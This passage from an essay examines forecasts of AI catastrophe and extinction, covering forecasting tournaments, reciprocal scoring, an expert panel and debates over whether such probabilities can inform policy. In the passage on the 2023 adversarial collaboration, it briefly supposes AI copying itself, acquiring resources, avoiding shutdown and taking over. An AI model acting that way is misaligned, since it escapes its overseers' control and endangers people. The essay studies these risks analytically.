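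They state that their averages summarise what experts believe and are not "calibrated real-world frequencies". Yet they also argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be "intolerable" under many risk-management frameworks, and that AI therefore needs much stronger safeguards. This argument treats the experts' belief as a measurement of the danger. A government might reasonably treat so much worry among specialists as a reason to act, but it would need some reason to trust their judgement.

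Grace doesn't regard the forecasts as very reliable either. The argument for collecting them is that any AI policy relies on a guess about the future, and the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. That is a good reason to publish the answers even if the true probability is nowhere near 5%.

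## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

AI Impacts could pay researchers for answering its survey but not for the accuracy of their forecasts about the next 100 years. Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy. Participants assign probabilities to questions such as who will win a foreign election, and the organisers score them once the answer is known. The psychologist Philip Tetlock used such tournaments to identify superforecasters, but most of the questions had answers within two years. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

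Tetlock runs the Forecasting Research Institute with Josh Rosenberg and Ezra Karger, the economist whose team found that college graduates gave far lower estimates when they answered in odds than in percentages. The institute asked about AI catastrophe in a large tournament in 2022 and in a debate among 22 people in 2023. Since 2025, it has also asked a panel that makes new forecasts every month.

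### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. (Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, gives these two numbers the other way round, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.)

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger says the organisers spent about six months on the tournament's definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. The organisers defined an AI catastrophe as AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, and AI extinction as AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive.

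The forecasters worked in four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone and wrote down reasons for them.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and reasons, and its members revised again.

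These are the final medians for AI:

| Outcome | Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts thought extinction by 2100 about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Most of that gap concerns whether a catastrophe will happen. The superforecasters' median for extinction was 18% of their median for catastrophe, and the experts' was 25%. Ratios of medians are only approximate, but the two groups seem to have roughly agreed on how often an AI catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone. Some teams thought it seldom would, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to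 spend resources on killing them, while others replied that an AI might need to succeed only once.

Within each group, the answers for extinction by 2100 varied so much that the second decimal place in 0.38% is not meaningful. The highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one, and at least one superforecaster in ten gave less than 1 in 5 million. All but two of the AI experts gave estimates between about 1 in 1,000 and near certainty.

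The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds during four months of argument, even among the most active, although the organisers paid for persuasive reasons. In the discussion below the announcement, some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback on a forecast and having forgotten the details by then. Others noted that about half the experts had dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists worry about AI, so the experts who took part may have been more worried than AI experts in general.

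In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and felt free to do so because they would not be proved wrong for decades. As evidence, the researchers note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. That pattern fits their explanation, but it would also appear if those participants sincerely believed that AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable.

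### Reciprocal scoring

For dates after 2030, the organisers replaced ordinary scoring with reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. They can't see each other's answers, and they win a prize only if all three match. They could all write zero and win without doing any research. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always researches a question properly, their best chance of matching her is to research it too.

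To test the method, Karger and colleagues recruited about 1,300 people online in June 2021 and asked them to forecast things like oil prices and Covid cases at the end of the month. One group could win $100 for being closest to the actual outcomes, and another for being closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third group entered a random draw. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of forecasts, the first group did slightly better.

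The method worked because the superforecasters on the panel were good at such questions. They were more accurate than any of the three groups. Nobody knows whether any panel is good at forecasting extinction, and reciprocal scoring can't correct a mistake that everyone shares, because their forecasts will still match.

It can also pull an answer away from what the forecaster believes. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, forecasters care partly about the truth and partly about the prize, and the best answer is a weighted average of what they believe and what they expect others to say. Take someone who believes a risk is 5%, expects others to say 1%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth:

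$$\frac{1 \times 5\% + 3 \times 1\%}{1 + 3} = 2\%$$

A bigger prize would move the answer even closer to 1%. Karger and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each person's information is right on average, so nobody expects the others to differ. The assumption may be reasonable for oil prices, but people who forecast extinction know they disagree.

The tournament dealt with this problem by asking people for their own forecasts and, separately, for predictions of what the experts and the superforecasters would say. The reciprocal score depended on the predictions, so an expert could put extinction at 25% and still score well by predicting that superforecasters would say 0.4%. But this arrangement mainly rewards people for anticipating other forecasters' answers, and gives them less reason to work on their own estimates.

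Participants with high reciprocal scores tended to be less worried. Among the top-scoring fifth of each group, the median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. There is reason to prefer these lower numbers if people who are good at predicting other forecasters are also good at predicting the distant future. Hadshar cites evidence of such a link for short-range forecasts, but not for long-range ones. The top fifth of AI experts was also only five people, and superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other.

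### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

Some readers thought the tournament had failed to change minds because the debate was too shallow. Superforecasters might never have seen the best arguments for AI risk, and they had dozens of other questions to answer. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues picked sceptics who had given AI extinction less than 1% in the tournament, and worried specialists whom they expected to give existential catastrophe more than 10%. Because they selected people with opposing views, the gap between the groups doesn't measure how opinion divides in general.

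In an adversarial collaboration, opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. Each participant had a video call with someone from the other side every two weeks. They looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would shift their estimates as much as possible.

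Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

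Another of the six had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover". That could lower the estimate without making the person any less worried, because the project's definition of existential catastrophe excluded a permanent takeover that left a billion people in comfort. Short of extinction, the definition required the world's population to stay below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

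By the end, both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the gap. Different expectations about the next few years did not explain much of it either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. If it happened, their estimate of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. Their estimate if it didn't happen, $x$, then has to satisfy

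$$0.01 \times 1\% + 0.99 \times x = 0.1\%$$

which makes $x$ about 0.09%. A finding of this kind would make the sceptics ten times as worried, but they were almost sure it would not come, and its absence would hardly move them. Taking both possibilities into account, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would close only about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant.

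The deeper disagreement was about reference classes, or which parts of the past resemble the arrival of advanced AI. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried group reasoned from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans appeared. Counting past cases cannot settle this dispute because the two groups disagree about which cases to count.

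The two sides also differed in how far they trusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Readers debated this under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project. One pointed out that sceptics can appeal to history, while anyone who predicts a break with history needs a longer argument. Another agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for their length. Both points seem right to some degree, so it remains unclear how much to discount an argument that has to be long.

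Over a longer period the groups were much closer. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI will cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable. If the danger were constant, 30% over a thousand years would come to about 2.7% by 2100, so the sceptics' estimate is consistent with thinking an existential catastrophe this century very unlikely. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

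Several sceptics did not find their own estimates reassuring. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". When the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. People whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred may therefore still agree on which risk deserves more money.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

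*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including people from industry and academia, who make monthly forecasts about AI. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. The ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered catastrophe, defined as in the tournament. The median expert gave an AI-caused catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050.

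The institute also had panelists assume a particular speed of progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
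|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Answers like these show how much of an estimate depends on a single assumption. Suppose slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities. Someone who held the median views for 2050 would then have to give rapid progress a 25% chance:

$$0.75 \times 1\% + 0.25 \times 5\% = 2\%$$

More than half of that 2% comes from the rapid scenario, even though it is less likely. Someone who became certain of rapid progress would have to raise their estimate from 2% to 5%, even if they didn't change their view of how dangerous such AI is. Two people who disagree about the 2% can use the same breakdown to see whether they disagree about the speed of AI progress or about its dangers. The real calculation is more complicated, because progress could also fall between the two scenarios.

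In the panel's first round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that rapid progress best described the state of AI. The average answer was 23%, which is close to the later 25% figure but is not a probability of rapid progress, though the institute at first presented it as one. Someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose that description also expects most of the panel to choose a different one. Readers pointed out the mistake in comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected its report.

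A conditional forecast is also not an estimate of what a policy would achieve. Karger and colleagues explained why in 2021, using the example of mask mandates. A forecaster might expect more Covid deaths in a year with a mandate than in a year without one, because governments impose mandates when many people are dying. Likewise, the fivefold difference between slow and rapid progress does not mean that slowing AI down would cut the danger by a factor of five. Careful regulation, for example, might slow AI progress and also prevent some catastrophes in other ways. To estimate the effect of a slowdown, the institute would have to ask about one that starts immediately, with everything else unchanged.

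Small differences in wording can make forecasts impossible to compare. After the 2022 tournament, superforecasters who assumed that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070 put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 1%. This follow-up question did not specify a cause, and the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause had already been 1%. Hadshar instead compares the follow-up estimate with their earlier figure of 0.225%, which covered only extinction caused by AI, and reports that the estimate more than quadrupled.

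### How the panel's figures relate to p(doom)

The panel's 2% is the chance of a global catastrophe by 2050, not of an existential one at any time, so it is not a p(doom). It can be compared with Hubinger's estimate, but only in one direction. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans by September 2036 above 10%, which implies a chance above 10% that it kills at least a tenth of them by 2050. That is more than five times the median expert's figure and more than twice the figure for rapid progress. Hubinger is therefore more worried than the typical expert on the panel, and the difference is not just one of definitions.

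The panel considers smaller disasters far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that before the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster was more pessimistic here, at 70%, while members of the public gave 35%. If such an event happens, the experts gave a one in four chance that it would come by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance of one by then. That is lower than the 21.5% from Saeri and colleagues' survey, even though 50 deaths would hardly have counted as a catastrophe there. The choice of experts and the use of a median instead of a mean may explain part of the difference.

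### What structured forecasting improved

A written definition of the forecast event makes it harder for forecasters to claim success afterwards. In the ninth round, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the round closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Many people would call that a restriction on safety grounds, but Anthropic had already released the models, so the suspension did not count. Without the requirement that the restriction apply to an initial release, forecasters on both sides could have argued that events had proved them right.

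Written reasons are useful even when they persuade nobody. A reader who doubts the superforecasters' 0.38% can look up the argument about remote populations and dispute it, but cannot recalculate the forecast from an essay as they could from a fault tree.

Changes in forecasts over time are the hardest thing to measure without a standing panel. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%, and in 2026 the panel's experts put it at 2%. The difference is not reliable evidence that experts have become less worried, because the tournament had only 30 AI experts and drew them from a different group. The panel has begun asking the same people again, which is a better way to measure change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the first question the panel repeated, on how AI will affect society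 by 2040.

It is still unclear whether the experts or the superforecasters are closer to the truth about extinction, and their record on nearer events hasn't settled it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no correlation between people's accuracy on such questions and their beliefs about existential risk.

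## Can a forecast of extinction be checked?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on estimates of extinction risk, because the estimates lack a sound basis and no realistic track record could show which forecasters exaggerate rare dangers. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise or as a guide to a company's private decisions.

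### Where a probability can come from

Narayanan and Kapoor want people to ask for the evidence behind a p(doom), as they would if two people announced an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. They recognise three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: counting similar cases, deducing it from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Counting past cases works well for car accidents, where an insurer's estimate might shift by 20% depending on which drivers it includes. It is harder for an event like Greece leaving the euro, which Tetlock has said could be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction from AI, people have proposed counting extinct animal species, upheavals like the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor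 reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

That goes a little too far, because the large mammals that died out after humans arrived are some evidence about what a more intelligent species can do. But the two sides of the 2023 debate couldn't agree on which cases to count, so this evidence doesn't give a probability both would accept.

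Theory helps scientists estimate the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how impacts become rarer as their energy rises, so they can estimate how often much larger ones occur. They can also use data from nuclear tests and some physics to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some forecasters have estimated when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as many computations as a human brain, but this assumption is much shakier than those behind the asteroid estimates, and it doesn't address loss of control.

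Even thousands of observations may not be enough. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, takes a data set of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a regular curve, and extends the curve to the whole human race. The result is a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years, which titotal advises readers not to take very seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude (a factor of a thousand) in the number of deaths, and the extrapolation covers another seven. The exponent that determines how steeply the curve falls also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Across seven orders of magnitude, that difference changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion:

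$$10^{7 \times (3 - 1.5)} = 10^{10.5} \approx 3 \times 10^{10}$$

The model may also be wrong, and this can matter more than its result. Suppose a model puts the probability of a disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly mistaken and the true probability is 1%. The overall probability is then about 1 in 10,000, and almost all of it comes from the guess about the model's error. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can supply the probability of its own error.

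The remaining basis for a forecast is judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it below 0.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the participants' written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer. One reason was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

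None of this rules out giving probabilities to one-off events. The blogger Scott Alexander defends the practice in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree. Alexander argues that a percentage expresses how likely an outcome is, not how much is known about it. The right estimate for heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction. How much evidence supports an estimate is a separate question, and Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint is that estimates of extinction risk have too little for a government to rely on.

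### Reasons a government can give

Narayanan and Kapoor also appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify, the ban also binds people who reject the forecast behind it. Those who lose by it deserve a better explanation than a forecaster's 10% estimate of extinction risk.

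This argument doesn't depend on whether the number is accurate. If a forecaster knew the exact probability but couldn't explain it, the government would still have no explanation to give the public. They praise the 2022 tournament for publishing its participants' reasons, even though they distrust its estimates.

Officials may also misunderstand the numbers. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower. They think experts express vague fears as exact-looking figures, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears.

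The principle is less helpful when inaction also exposes people to something they haven't agreed to. Reasonable people can reject both the belief that advanced AI is dangerous and the belief that it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because a restriction takes away an existing freedom. Someone who thinks companies are risking everyone's lives would put that burden on the companies, and no forecast can settle which of them is right.

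### Telling two forecasters apart

A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might still point to a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with a thought experiment about scoring rules, which are formulas for grading forecasts once the outcome is known. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance scores $\ln 0.7 \approx -0.36$ if it rains and $\ln 0.3 \approx -1.20$ if it stays dry, so scores closer to zero are better. The Brier score uses the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Both are "proper", meaning forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe.

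Narayanan and Kapoor compare two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, on events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%. F is the better forecaster, but according to their essay, F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better score under logarithmic scoring, and on the order of a trillion under Brier scoring. They conclude that if a forecaster systematically overestimates rare dangers, the error is "simply empirically undetectable".

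The size of these numbers depends heavily on a detail of the set-up, which is that F and G answer different questions. The number of questions needed is roughly

$$N = 2.7 \times \frac{v}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is F's average lead per question and $v$ is the variance of that lead, which measures how much luck moves it from one question to the next. (The 2.7 comes from the 95% requirement.) For the logarithmic score, the formula gives:

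| Set-up | Average lead $d$ | Variance $v$ | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| F and G answer different questions | 0.000025 | 0.5 | About 2 billion each |
| They answer the same questions | 0.000025 | 0.000025 | About 108,000 |
| They answer the same questions, all about events below 1% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | About 1,080 |

The essay's figure of a hundred million forecasts is a scaling estimate, $1/0.01^4$, that leaves out the constants. Including them raises the number required by the essay's own set-up about twentyfold, so Narayanan and Kapoor understated their case there. But when F and G answer different questions, nearly all of the difference between their scores comes from whose events were more predictable and who had more surprises. When they answer the same questions, they give identical answers to 99 out of 100, and the luck on those cancels exactly. Under the Brier score, the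 three counts are about 2 trillion, 81,000 and 810.

F gains a little each time a rare event fails to happen and loses a lot when an event that F thought almost impossible happens, but the formula treats good and bad luck as symmetrical. Correcting for this adds about a quarter to the logarithmic counts for shared questions, so 1,080 becomes nearly 1,400. F will usually be ahead after the first question about a rare event, but a single surprise can erase that lead, and after 200 of these questions F is ahead only about 82% of the time. The lead becomes dependable only near the number of questions in the table.

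Organisers of forecasting tournaments normally ask everyone the same questions, so 108,000 is a fairer figure than a hundred million. That is still far out of reach, since the 2022 tournament had 172 questions. About 1,100 questions on unlikely events would be a big but not absurd project, provided the events were mostly independent.

There is also a simpler test, which doesn't need a perfect forecaster for comparison. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, and sees none of them happen, has probably been exaggerating, because the chance of that result would be only about 5% if the forecasts were right:

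$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

So "undetectable" is too strong for dangers of around 1%, but much closer to the truth for the rarest ones. If G's floor were 1 in 10,000 and every question concerned an event less likely than that, F would need about 108,000 questions to reliably outscore G. With a floor of one in a million, F would need about 11 million. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also notes that evaluating rare events can take large samples even with a suitable score.

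The problem is worse for forecasts of quantities. A forecast of how many people AI accidents will kill next year might give a probability to every possible number, including enormous ones. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that two such forecasts can get almost the same average score under a proper scoring rule, however much they disagree about how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises at the extreme end. On a yes-or-no question, a proper scoring rule does favour the more accurate probability on average, even if only slightly.

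### Whether skill carries over to extinction

Even if F passed the test on 1,400 rare events, Narayanan and Kapoor would question whether that result is relevant to AI. If someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections announced, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year, few people would believe it, because there is no reason to think that skill at one kind of question extends to the other.

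This objection is the best argument in the essay, and it holds however the arithmetic is corrected. A forecaster could do very well on rare floods, bank failures and plane crashes by looking up how often they have happened. That method is useless for extinction from AI, which has no past cases. Good scores on rare events would show that a forecaster doesn't exaggerate small probabilities in general, which is worth knowing, but they wouldn't show that the forecaster understands what a superintelligence would do.

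Forecasting skill can fail to carry over even between closely related subjects. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay of predictions by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The technical predictions held up, including that chatbots would reason in notes to themselves and then become agents, but most of the political and cultural ones did not. Nardo's explanation is that extending trend lines can predict AI's abilities but often fails for politics. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends on both its abilities and politics. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, treats how forecasting success declines on unusual kinds of question as still unknown, even for AI systems that match the best human forecasters on ordinary ones.

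Waiting for the deadline doesn't help much, because people can only score the forecast if humanity survives. If humanity is still here in September 2036, someone who gave extinction a 10% chance will have given survival 90%, and someone who gave extinction 0.1% will have given survival 99.9%. Survival would therefore favour the lower forecast by only 1.11 to 1, which is hardly any evidence.

### The case for stating a number anyway

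Soon after the essay appeared, Hickman (2024) replied to it in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman worked at the forecasting site Metaculus and, before that, at the Forecasting Research Institute. The reply makes the familiar point, among others, that words are vaguer than numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, recommend policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", which different readers will take to mean very different probabilities.

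Hickman's best example of a useful forecast without an obvious reference class is the war in Ukraine. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The site's combined forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. As late as 9 February, Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Readers could see from the forecast that an invasion was becoming more likely, which they could not learn from conflicting articles. But these forecasters could follow troop movements and got their answer within three months, so the example is weaker support for forecasting extinction than for forecasting wars.

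Another of Hickman's examples is instructive partly because it contains a mistake. An optimist puts extinction from AI at 1 in a million and a pessimist puts it at 10%. Then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day, which the optimist had given a 1% chance and the pessimist 80%. In Hickman's story, the optimist's estimate of extinction rises to 1 in 1,000 and the pessimist's to 10.2%. The pessimist's numbers are consistent, but the optimist's are not:

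$$0.01 \times 0.001 = 0.00001$$

A 1% chance of the attack and a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction after it imply at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction, which is ten times the optimist's original estimate for extinction by any route. To stay consistent, the optimist could raise the estimate to at most 1 in 10,000 after the attack. The inconsistency helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught it if the optimist had said "very unlikely" before the attack and "a bit more likely" after it. Numerical estimates let people check whether a forecaster's beliefs are consistent, even when they can't test those beliefs against events.

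Hickman also thinks these exercises help policymakers mainly by identifying the precursors of catastrophe, and that the exact spread of p(doom) estimates matters less. Forecasts of events like the grid attack can be scored. But as the cruxes of the 2023 debate showed, people may agree on what to watch for and still find that the likely answers would hardly change their minds.

### What a refusal to estimate implies

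A government that declines to estimate the danger still has to decide whether to restrict AI. To use made-up figures, suppose a restriction costs $100 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people. If the government values each life at $1 million, the catastrophe would cost $800 trillion. With $p$ as the probability of the catastrophe, the restriction is worth its price if

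$$0.1 \times p \times \$800 \text{ trillion} > \$100 \text{ billion}$$

which is true whenever $p$ is above 1 in 800. A government that turns the restriction down because it costs too much is acting as if $p$ were lower than that, even if no official has ever written down a number.

Narayanan and Kapoor have an answer to this. A court that acquits someone for lack of proof isn't declaring that the person is probably innocent. Similarly, a government might reject a restriction because its supporters haven't made their case. That position is coherent, but the essay also says that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. This is itself a probability judgement about the same unprecedented event, and a reader commenting on the essay asked how anyone so unsure about the danger could be confident about that. The reader also wanted policies that do well whether the risk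 turns out to be high or negligible.

Another commenter made a subtler objection, which applies more to the "tenth" in the example than to $p$. If people would certainly deflect any large asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid is close to zero, but that doesn't mean nobody needs to work on deflection. Scientists can calculate the danger from asteroids with no human response, then ask how much deflection would change it. AI has no such baseline, because a company that wants to sell its systems already tries to make them do what users want. A p(doom) therefore mixes the danger with the forecaster's guess about how hard people will work to prevent it, while a government needs to know how much its own action would reduce the danger.

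### Ranges instead of single values

If a single percentage hides how little a forecaster knows, a range might show it. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest, asked 42 people who follow the subject to estimate six steps that lead to a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, assuming that someone builds an artificial general intelligence. One step was that safe systems prove harder to build than superficially attractive unsafe ones, and another was that AI gains enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The average answers multiply to

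$$0.972 \times 0.728 \times 0.625 \times 0.851 \times 0.570 \times 0.872 \approx 18.7\%$$

The essay then picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Their geometric mean (the 5,000th root of their product) was 1.6%.

The essay presents 1.6% as its best estimate, but this is a poor guide to how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose there is an even chance that the true danger is 0.1% or 20%. The geometric mean is 1.4%, but someone who has to live through it faces a chance of

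$$0.5 \times 0.1\% + 0.5 \times 20\% = 10.05\%$$

By the same reasoning, the relevant figure is the ordinary average of the 5,000 results, which should again be about 18.7% because the computer chose each answer independently. Even that may be too low, because choosing independently assumes that a person's view of one step is unrelated to their view of the next, and someone who is pessimistic about one step may well be pessimistic about all six. When asked directly for the overall probability, survey respondents gave an average answer of 23.2%.

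This also weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting inflated forecasts. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so they suggest that an unsure forecaster will lean towards the high end of a range. But a proper score rewards reporting the average of the range, as they acknowledge in a footnote. In the example, that average is 10.05%, which is about half of 20% and about 100 times 0.1%, but it isn't an exaggeration.

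The range is still useful because it shows how much there is to learn. In the example, the $100 billion restriction would be slightly too expensive if the danger is 0.1% and a bargain if it is 20%, so research to find out which is right would be valuable. If the danger were known to be 10%, such research would be pointless. The *Dissolving* essay similarly recommends that funders spend much more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk.

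But a range needs evidence too. The 5,000 results show how much 42 people disagree, and the truth could lie outside anything they imagined. Very wide ranges are also hard to criticize, since almost no outcome would count against a forecast of "between 0.001% and 50%".

### The record on AI progress

Narayanan and Kapoor do see a role for forecasts of AI milestones, such as test results and economic effects, because these events are neither unique nor rare. They warn that a poorly chosen definition can make such a forecast less useful. In 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would reach "parity" with human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but only because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought that passing such exams meant little for policy.

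Many milestone forecasts now have answers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of them in October. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Some of the forecasts in Todd's review, including one of Todd's own, were:

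| What they forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
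| AI solves an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 (OpenAI's computer-checked proof on the Navier–Stokes problem) |

The 2022 tournament supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute examined four of the tournament's questions about AI, three on language models' scores and one on the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of the four questions a probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad result, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

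The four questions were not independent, because one fact, that language models improved faster than expected, largely decided them all. If they had been independent, we could multiply the ratios between the two groups' probabilities, and the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. Taken singly, the questions favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, and the combined evidence is probably closer to that range than to 65 to 1.

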